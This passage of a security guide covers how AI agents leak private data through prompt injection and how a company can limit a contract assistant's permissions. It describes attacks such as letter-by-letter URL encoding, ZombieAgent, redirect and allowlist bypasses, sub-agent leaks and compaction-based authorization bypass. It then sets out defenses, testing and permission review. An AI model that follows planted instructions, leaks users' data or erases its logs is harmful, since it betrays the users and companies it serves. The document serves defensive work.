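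Ayush Paul's letter-by-letter attack, reported in July 2026, worked because the rule accepted links in fetched pages, so anyone who ran a website could create as many permitted addresses as they liked. Paul's site offered 27 links at a time, one for each letter and one for a hyphen. Each choice carried log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, and *The Read-Only Lie* estimates that the whole attack needed roughly 30 requests, or 143 bits. The leak included Paul's home city, which he had never told Claude. Claude had inferred it from the name of a school hackathon.

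The site showed the planted text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder for a person to discover. Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally and paid no bounty. The fix stopped the tool from opening links found in fetched pages. As a result, the agent can't click through a long manual or a multi-page list unless a search returns the next page or the user supplies its address.

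The contract assistant would need a stricter rule than the one in the June documentation. `read_document` is a client-side tool, so every address in Calder's PDF would count as permitted, and the PDF could supply an address for each letter. The fix Willison describes covers links in fetched pages but doesn't cover addresses in a customer's own documents. Anthropic suggests turning the tool off, limiting the number of requests or restricting the domains if data theft is a concern.

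### Addresses in an independent public index

OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT followed two reports by the security company Radware. The first was about ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's deep research feature, which can search a user's inbox as well as the web. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* describes how a planted email made the agent find an employee's name and address and send them to an outside server in a web request. The user only had to ask for research on their inbox. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) notes that OpenAI's servers sent the data directly, so a business customer could not have caught the request on its own network.

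Radware reported ShadowLeak in June 2025 and knew of no real attacks that had used it. OpenAI later published a planted email that closely matches The Record's description, and said the email worked 50% of the time in testing with one particular request.

OpenAI fixed the flaw by early August. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026), ChatGPT could then open addresses only exactly as supplied, and could no longer build new ones by adding words or a user's data.

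In September 2025, Radware reported an attack called *ZombieAgent* that got around the rule against altering web addresses. The planted email contained a ready-made address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out private data by opening the matching addresses one at a time, unchanged. OpenAI fixed this in December and tightened its limits on links that came from email.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) sets out a rule based on whether an address was already public:

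1. A crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the addresses of public pages. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If it finds a match, the agent can load the page.
4. If it finds none, it either tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning before the page opens.

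An address that the crawler found independently of a conversation is unlikely to contain private data from that conversation. But if the crawler also recorded the addresses that agents requested, an address containing a leaked secret could enter the index.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and decided it would not be enough. A trusted site may redirect visitors to an untrusted one, and a check on the original address would miss this. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, because people visit far more sites than any list contains. Users might learn to click through them without reading.

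The index gives an agent most of the public web, but not pages behind a login, pages published since the crawler's last visit, or most pages that a site creates in response to a search. A buyer could therefore get the text of a law but perhaps not a price list that Norvale published this morning.

The agent's choice among indexed pages can still leak data. Rehberger notes in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, on his blog Embrace The Red, that anyone with a larger website probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough to represent each letter and digit. An attacker could use thousands of pages to represent a larger vocabulary. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its technical paper. Rehberger still considers the rule a significant improvement, but warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about it and may omit it from new features.

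### Why limits on repeated requests help

Spelling out a message with one page per letter usually means opening some pages more than once. Rehberger suggests that the software either keep each page for a few minutes and reuse it, or refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. The attacker's server then receives at most one request for each page. With 27 pages, the attacker can learn only which ones the agent opened and in what order, or about 95 bits for the whole session. If the requests arrive out of order, the limit falls to 27 bits. Without either measure, the total grows by 4.75 bits per request.

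An attacker can avoid repeats by using more pages. Radware's attack used numbered addresses to give each letter a different page for each position in the message, which also preserved the order. To send 30 letters and digits this way, the attacker needs 36 × 30 = 1,080 pages available. The attacker's server can create them instantly if the tool follows links from fetched pages, but the crawler must have recorded all of them beforehand if the tool requires an index. Limiting repeats therefore adds more protection when the tool requires an index than when it follows links.

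A limit on repeat requests has almost no effect on how much can leak when there are many pages and few requests. Twenty choices from 1,000 pages carry about 199 bits with or without repeats. A cap on the number of requests helps in either case. Three requests to those pages can reveal at most about 30 bits through the choice of page, although that could be enough for three exact prices. Anthropic's tool lets developers set a cap but has none by default.

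### Any page on a listed domain

A domain list names the websites that a tool may contact. Before each request, the program checks the domain in the address against the list and refuses the request if the domain is missing. If the site redirects the request, the program must repeat the check on the new address. The agent can then read live pages and use search forms on the listed sites, so it could look up today's base rate or a law that nobody had saved.

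The agent can write anything in the address after the site's name, so each request can carry as much data to a listed site as `fetch_url` could. The company therefore can't list its suppliers' websites. If it listed Calder's so that buyers could check the current terms, an injected agent could send Calder the rival's price by putting it in an address.

Listing only sites that the company trusts is safer, and such a list blocked every leak in Lan and colleagues' experiment. But some lists have contained mistakes:

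- The program may compare names badly. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052* describes how earlier versions of Claude Code checked only the beginning of a site's name, so an attacker could register a longer name that began the same way. Anthropic also warns about letters from other alphabets that look identical to Latin ones.
- The company that owns a listed domain may let it expire. Salesforce's list for its Agentforce product included an expired domain, which researchers then registered, as Willison, in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, recounts.

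Even when the list contains the right names, a redirect on a listed site can lead to an unlisted one. ChatGPT's earlier check always accepted addresses on Microsoft's search site, Bing. Tenable's *TRA-2025-06* (2025) found that Bing gave every site in its search results a Bing address that forwarded visitors to the site, so an attacker could get past the check by using the Bing address for a site they controlled. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* reported a page on Anthropic's claude.com that would redirect a visitor to any address. Checking every redirect would stop a tool from following these links, but it can't stop a listed service from making a request of its own, as Teams did in EchoLeak.

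Sites on an allowlist can also leak data if outsiders can write to them or see activity on them. The default allowlist in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public service for recording web requests, where anyone could create an address and see what was sent to it. Claude Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's API. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker supplied a key to their own Anthropic account and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had already described nearly the same route for Claude's code-running tool.

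An injected agent may be able to signal an attacker without sending any files. Claude Code pre-approved Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that the site counted requests for certain files as downloads. An injected agent could send a signal by choosing which of the attacker's files to request, which raised that file's download count. OSV's record of the same flaw, *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), rates it 6.0 out of 10.

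A company can reduce these risks by allowing only complete addresses instead of whole sites. If the only permitted address is the central bank's base-rate page, the agent cannot add data to it. However, requesting a fixed page does not require a language model, so the program that saves pages every morning can do it instead.

### Any page after the user confirms

The agent can propose any address if the user must confirm each request. The program pauses, shows the user the address, and fetches the page only if the user agrees. It must fetch exactly the address it showed, and each approval should cover only one request. This restores every use of `fetch_url` that the user is willing to approve.

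OpenAI's version, Safe Url, tries to detect when a request would send information from the conversation to a third party. It either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. In deep research, OpenAI applies it to searches as well as page visits. Showing users the information itself helps more than showing them a long address, because few people would notice a price encoded in the address.

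Data can then leak only through requests the user approves by mistake. A buyer comparing Calder's contract with its website would expect a request to Calder's site, so an extra number in the address might not seem odd. The agent's choice of even an ordinary address can reveal up to log₂ *N* bits, and the buyer would see nothing wrong with the address. Frequent confirmation requests make mistaken approvals more likely.

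*The Read-Only Lie* suggests asking less often by letting the user approve a site for a whole conversation. The agent can then follow links within that site but not to other sites. This protects against unfamiliar sites that the agent finds while browsing. It protects the company much less, because a buyer who wants to read Calder's terms would approve Calder's site.

### A separate agent for the web

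The company could split the work between two agents. A web agent would search and open pages but have no access to the contracts. The contract assistant would read the contracts and the web agent's findings but have no web tool. Planted text on a web page could still mislead the web agent, but that agent would have no contracts to leak. If Calder's PDF misled the contract assistant, the assistant would have no way to contact Calder.

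This works only if private data can't pass from the contract assistant to the web agent. In the Antigravity attack that Willison describes, the main agent collected passwords and code, then had a browser sub-agent visit an address that contained them. Using a second agent for web work offered no protection, because the main agent could tell it where to go. The company's program should pass the web agent only the buyer's own words.

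The web agent then lacks details that the buyer didn't mention. If the buyer asks how much interest the company owes Calder today, the web agent doesn't know which country's base rate the contract uses. The company could let the contract assistant choose from a fixed menu of eight base rates. Each choice would give the web agent at most three bits of information, and Calder wouldn't see the choice if the pages came from central banks. Otherwise the buyer has to supply the missing details and might include something confidential. The company also has to run and maintain two agents.

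### Web research before private documents

One agent can do both jobs if it finishes with the web before it opens any contracts. The session starts with web tools and no private data. Once the agent has collected its pages, the program removes the web tools for the rest of the session and adds the document tools. A planted web page could still cause a false answer in the second stage, but the agent could not send what it reads there to an outsider through a web tool.

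This order works for comparing a contract with a supplier's current terms, because the agent can save the terms first. But if a contract cites an unfamiliar safety standard, the agent learns which standard it needs only after losing web access, so the buyer would have to start a new session and type the standard's name. This reveals whatever the buyer types, but an injected agent can't directly control what they type.

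The program must remove the web tools permanently and start each session without memories of private documents. Such a rule can easily miss a case. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already used connectors, which link it to accounts such as Gmail, but Radware found that it could still use its memory first and connectors afterward. Instructions planted in its memory could make ChatGPT read an email from the attacker through a connector and leak data.

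Many research tools mix the two stages. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, shows a single run that uses both web search and private file stores, and Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* warns that data can leak from one connected tool to another during such runs. OpenAI's guide also describes how ChatGPT's version asks the user clarifying questions before the research begins. The company could use that step to collect the details needed for a web search before the agent opens any contract.

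### The options compared

| Option | What it restores | What can still leak to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copies only | Cited pages, attachments and a fixed set of current facts | Nothing through the agent's reading |
| Addresses the user typed | Any public page whose address the buyer has | Nothing if the program fetches them all first; otherwise, which ones the agent opens |
| Addresses from a search tool | Current facts and open-ended research | The query, and up to log₂ *N* bits per page opened |
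| Addresses in a public index | Most established public pages | Up to log₂ *N* bits per page opened |
| Any page on listed domains | Live pages and forms on those sites | Anything sent to a listed site that relays or exposes it |
| Any page after confirmation | Any page the buyer approves | Anything the buyer fails to notice |
| Separate web agent | Research based on the buyer's own words | Details the buyer types, or data passed from the contract assistant |
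| Web research first | Research that doesn't depend on a contract's contents | Details the buyer types, or private data left in memory |

For the contract assistant, stored copies are the best choice. With pages saved at filing and the fixed list saved every morning, the assistant can answer 990 of the 1,000 questions in the invented log. Four of the other ten need pages that the company could not save, and a live web tool would probably meet the same obstacles. The tool might help with the remaining six, but buyers can look those up themselves in about an hour, and that extra work matters less than the risk of giving Calder a route to its rival's prices.

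The company adds these rules to its policy:

```
WEB          No web tool for the assistant or its sub-agents

SAVED PAGES  Pages cited in a contract, saved at filing
             A fixed list of base-rate and late-payment pages,
             saved every morning by a program without a model
             No live request when a copy is missing
```

A company whose buyers research suppliers every day would have a stronger reason to run a separate web agent. Buyers would type their questions directly into this agent, which would have no connection to the contract assistant or the document store. It could use a public index to decide which pages to open, because its choice of pages could leak only what the buyer had typed.

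## Testing the permissions and keeping them narrow

One wrong setting could give the contract assistant access that its written policy forbids, and the company might not notice until data had leaked. Before staff use the assistant, the company should test it on a copy of the document store with every layer of enforcement switched on. It should retest whenever the permissions change, because permissions tend to grow.

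### The acceptance test

Half of the test is 300 real questions from the company's log that the assistant must still answer. Most ask about notice periods, prices or clauses. A few need a web page that nobody saved, and the assistant answers those correctly by naming the missing source. Testers should ask the questions from several accounts, including those of a packaging buyer who may open 140 contracts and a lawyer who may open all 2,000, because a fault may affect only one account.

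The other half consists of 300 contracts with planted instructions, each paired with an ordinary question that leads the agent to it. The contracts should vary in wording, in where the instructions are hidden and in what they tell the agent to do. A run fails if a forbidden call goes through or an unauthorised request leaves the company. Testers should also record forbidden calls that the software refused. A refused call isn't a failure, but it shows that the model followed the planted instructions. If the model attempts no forbidden calls, as in Shavit's pilot with GPT-5.2, the run tests the model's resistance and not its permissions.

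Some test runs should be long, because when a session nears the model's limit on input text, the program running the model often replaces earlier turns with a model-written summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes a banking agent whose summary listed a blocked transfer to an attacker as unfinished work. The software that set the agent's permissions then used the summary and allowed the transfer. With a small model writing the summaries, attacks that Progent had blocked earlier in a session succeeded after the summary about as often as on an undefended agent. The contract assistant has a fixed policy, so a summary can't widen its permissions, but its limit of 20 contracts per question would fail if the program restarted the count after each summary.

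### Checking network traffic and answers

Lan and colleagues found that an agent can leak a price and still give the buyer a harmless answer. Testers should therefore log outgoing connections from the assistant's machines, the document store and every program the company found when it traced the assistant's outputs. Any connection that the policy doesn't list is a failure, so testers don't need to search the requests for stolen text, which the agent may have encoded or split up.

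The web addresses in the planted text should point to a test server that the company runs elsewhere. Its log will show every visit, including those a messaging app's servers make to fetch link previews.

Network logs don't show whether the assistant gave a false notice period, so testers also need to read its answers. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a defence that blocks unauthorised tool calls, excludes attacks that only change the agent's text, because they produce no call to block. Narrower permissions won't prevent false answers, so testers should report these separately from leaks.

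### Five measures to report together

Surapani and colleagues argue that a least-privilege system needs more than an attack-prevention score, and they observe that studies almost always omit false denials. The company should report five figures:

- **Attack success:** the share of planted contracts that led to a forbidden call or an unauthorised request.
- **False denials:** the share of legitimate questions for which the software refused something the assistant needed.
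- **User burden:** the number of approvals that employees had to give per 100 questions.
- **Delay:** the time that the checks added to a typical answer.
- **Audit quality:** the share of sampled calls for which a reviewer, using only the log, can establish who asked, what the agent requested, which rule applied and what came back.

These invented results show four versions of the assistant with the same attack success rate:

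| Version | Attack success | False denials | Approvals per 100 questions | Added delay | Calls explained from the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every call | 0% | 100% | 0 | None | 20 of 20 |
| Asks the employee before every call | 0% | 1% | 300 | 20 seconds | 20 of 20 |
| Company's policy, logging only answers | 0% | 1% | 0 | 0.1 seconds | 0 of 20 |
| Company's policy, logging every call | 0% | 1% | 0 | 0.1 seconds | 19 of 20 |

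Only the last version is fit for use. In the version that asks before every call, employees might stop reading the requests or start refusing too many. A user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes.

Poor logs are common. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in every environment. The assistant must not be able to edit its own log, because a prompt injection could then make it erase evidence of the attack.

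### What zero successful attacks can show

Suppose each attack has the same chance *p* of success and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no success in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
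| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an attack fails in all 20 test runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about one in seven, at 95% confidence. For larger tests, 3/*n* closely approximates this upper limit, where *n* is the number of runs.

Running 20 planted contracts 15 times each also makes 300 runs, but they are not independent. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents exceed their authority, running each task four times. Among tasks in which an agent did so at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of runs. If planted contracts behaved similarly, running each one 15 times would almost certainly expose any that could work, but would add little else. If no run succeeded, the test would show only that fewer than about 14% of such contracts can work, which limits the overall success rate to about 12%. The company would learn far more from 300 different contracts,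 which would lower that limit to 1%.

Neither bound covers an attacker who adapts, because the calculation applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the test attacks. Calder can choose whichever wording works, and could try out wordings on the same commercial model before sending its PDF. More runs of the fixed attacks would have lowered the calculated bound for PIGuard without revealing the weakness that Ma and colleagues found with adaptive attacks. The company can add a round in which a second model rewrites the failed attacks, but if none of the rewritten attacks succeeded, the result would cover only that model and that number of attempts.

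### Calling the tools without the model

The company can assume that an attacker completely controls the model, so that it does not have to guess how often the model will be fooled. Testers bypass the model and send hostile calls directly to the software that runs the tools, using an ordinary buyer's session.

| Hostile call | Required result |
|---|---|
| `fetch_url` or `send_email`, including variants with capitals or invisible characters | Refused, with nothing sent |
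| `read_document` for a contract that the buyer may not open | Refused, without confirming that the contract exists |
| `read_document` with a list of numbers, a wildcard or an empty value | Refused |
| `read_document` for a 21st contract | Refused, giving the limit as the reason |
| `search_documents` for a phrase found only in a forbidden contract | No title, extract or count |
| Either reading tool with another employee's name added | Refused, or the name ignored |
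| Either reading tool with an expired token | Refused |
| Any tool, called by a sub-agent | Refused |

Testers should record which layer stopped each call, then repeat the calls with that layer switched off in the test copy. Otherwise a working policy check could hide a network rule that blocks nothing.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, ran this kind of test on ScopeGate, a program that checks each call's tool and arguments against rules written by people. ScopeGate refused all 48 hostile calls, which included altered tool names, invisible characters and values of the wrong type. The test also exposed a fault in an earlier version, which compared each payment with a ceiling but let through a special value meaning "not a number" that ordinary comparisons fail to catch. An attacking model then made 40 attempts, learning the reason for each refusal. It produced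 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. In a separate check, ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls.

Mellafe Zuvic says these results apply only to the calls and number of attempts tested. The error formula doesn't help much here, because the 48 calls were hand-picked and fixed code gives the same result however often a tester repeats a call. The test's value depends on whether the list covers every tool, argument and kind of malformed value. The ten harmless calls are weak evidence about false denials, because even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as 26%.

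Companies can't assume that their software already makes such checks. Mellafe Zuvic examined three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three could limit which tools an agent had, but by default none checked the values in each call against a policy before running it. LangChain's default code made a payout account change that ScopeGate refused.

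Direct calls can't show whether the information behind the rules is correct. *Agenra* (2026), which describes another system for checking calls, warns that a compromised directory can supply a wrong address even when the checker applies its rule correctly. If someone files a confidential settlement among the packaging contracts, the assistant will pass every test and still show the settlement to a packaging buyer.

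### How permissions widen

A test result describes the permissions on the day of the test, but they can widen later without anyone editing the main policy. A tool's supplier may add a function in an update, which Surapani and colleagues call tool-set drift. An administrator may grant an exception for an urgent job and forget to remove it. Another team may connect its agent to the assistant. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for withdrawing them, letting them expire or auditing whether they were still valid.

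*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the permissions an agent holds but doesn't need at each step. Suppose a task consists of reading a file, changing a setting and sending a message, and each step needs a different permission. An agent that holds all three throughout has two unneeded permissions at each step, for a total of six. If it receives each permission only when needed but never loses one, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission also expires after its step, the total is zero.

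Yu and colleagues also tested a small model, Qwen2 7B, on a simulated email task. After the model had sent an approved message, it received a planted delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another message to an outsider. The second message went out in all nine attacked runs with lasting permissions and in none of the three with permissions that expired after each step. The expired permission blocked the message whatever the model did. The agent completed the required steps in every run. Deciding when a permission is no longer needed is the harder problem, and the researchers had specified this in advance for every step.

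### Vetting a new tool

A tool's description is poor evidence of what the tool does. Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested *ToolGuardian*, a vetting system, on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. The malicious tools kept the descriptions and visible functions of real open-source tools but secretly did things such as sending documents to an outside server. ToolGuardian turns evidence about each tool into simple facts, then applies written rules to decide whether to reject the tool, restrict it, admit it with a warning or admit it freely.

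| Evidence, each row adding to the last | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% |
| Requests to the operating system | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% |
| Effects in a trial run with simulated services | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% |
| Source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% |

The trial run gave the best balance, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of malicious tools the system rejected (75%) with the share of its rejections that were correct (100%). But the system admitted the other two malicious tools with restrictions and also restricted all eight harmless tools. Reading the source code exposed another malicious tool but also revealed powerful functions in harmless ones. A person would still need to decide which restrictions to lift, and 16 tools are too few to predict error rates elsewhere.

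ToolGuardian also checks calls while an agent works. It classified all 20 test cases correctly, although Ravindran and Deochake had designed the rules and the cases together. A simpler version of the checker, written as ordinary code, also got all 20 right. When the researchers removed its rules about combinations of actions, it wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step cases. In one such combination, an agent reads database records with one harmless tool and posts them to an outside project page with another.

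Before adding a tool to the contract assistant, the company should run it in isolation and compare its network and file activity with its description. It should then approve only the version it tested, so that any update needs a new check.

### Permissions that combine across agents

Two agents can each stay within their own permissions and still be dangerous together. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such pairs from the permissions alone, without running the agents. The analysis first measures how far apart two actions are in the company's structure:

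*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the number of levels between the top of the company and the smallest unit that contains both actions, and *F* rises from 1 to 2 with the sensitivity of the data. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, one level below the top, so sensitive actions in the two departments are 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22, apart. Actions that share no unit smaller than the whole company are 1.75 × 1/2, or about 0.88, apart.

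The analysis then links two agents if their actions are far enough apart and either one can write something the other reads or they can exchange messages. In a worked example with ten agents, the distance threshold for a link was about 0.22. A separate limit of 0.5 applied to the distance between any two actions that one agent could perform itself or reach through others.

Two agents broke that limit. The analysis also flagged two pairs in which both agents were within the limit. In one pair, one agent could both influence the other and approve its access. In the other pair, the agent requesting a release wrote the evidence that the approving agent read. Parisel built the example to illustrate these cases and did not test the method on a real company, so the method's rate of false alarms is unknown. The method also ignores the order of actions and treats reading and deleting the same file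 as zero distance apart.

If the company let the contract assistant save notes that the purchasing agent reads before emailing suppliers, Calder's planted text could reach the purchasing agent in a note and make it email the rival's price. Parisel's method lets a company name areas that must stay separate, such as contracts and outside email, and flags linked agents that together can reach both. *AgentCap* (2026) adds a check during use that lets an agent pass authority to another only where the policy allows it and only in a narrower form.

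### The review routine

The company should review the permissions every three months and before any change that could widen them. Surapani and colleagues recommend renewed approval when a tool is added, its interface changes or an agent starts delegating work. The company should also review the permissions when it changes the model, because the earlier results may not hold for the new one.

Each review should remove permissions that nobody has used for 90 days, but the reviewer should ask the owner first because some permissions are needed only once a year. The assistant uses both of its tools daily, so unneeded permissions are more likely to involve the data those tools can reach. For example, a buyer who moved to another department may still have access to 140 packaging contracts. If no legitimate question has needed more than 12 contracts, the limit of 20 could fall to 15.

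An exception needs an end date when it is granted. Suppose an auditor needs the bank details that `read_document` normally removes. The administrator grants access to the auditor alone for ten days, and software withdraws it on the last day. Any extension requires a new request. Withdrawal must also stop calls already in progress, an item on Surapani and colleagues' checklist for new systems. Bank details the model has already read will remain in its open sessions and their summaries, so the company should close those sessions too. A direct call the next morning should confirm that the details are gone.

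```
REVIEW       Every three months, and before a change to
               a tool, its version or its description
               the model or its standing instructions
               a program that displays or stores answers
               a connection to another agent
             At once after a suspected injection or leaked credential

TESTS        Direct hostile calls to every tool
             The acceptance test, with new planted contracts
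             Analysis of permissions combined across agents

REMOVE       Any permission unused for 90 days, unless its owner
             gives a reason to keep it

EXCEPTIONS   One named employee, one permission, one reason
             End date at most 14 days away
             Withdrawn by software, with open sessions closed
             Checked by a direct call the next day
```
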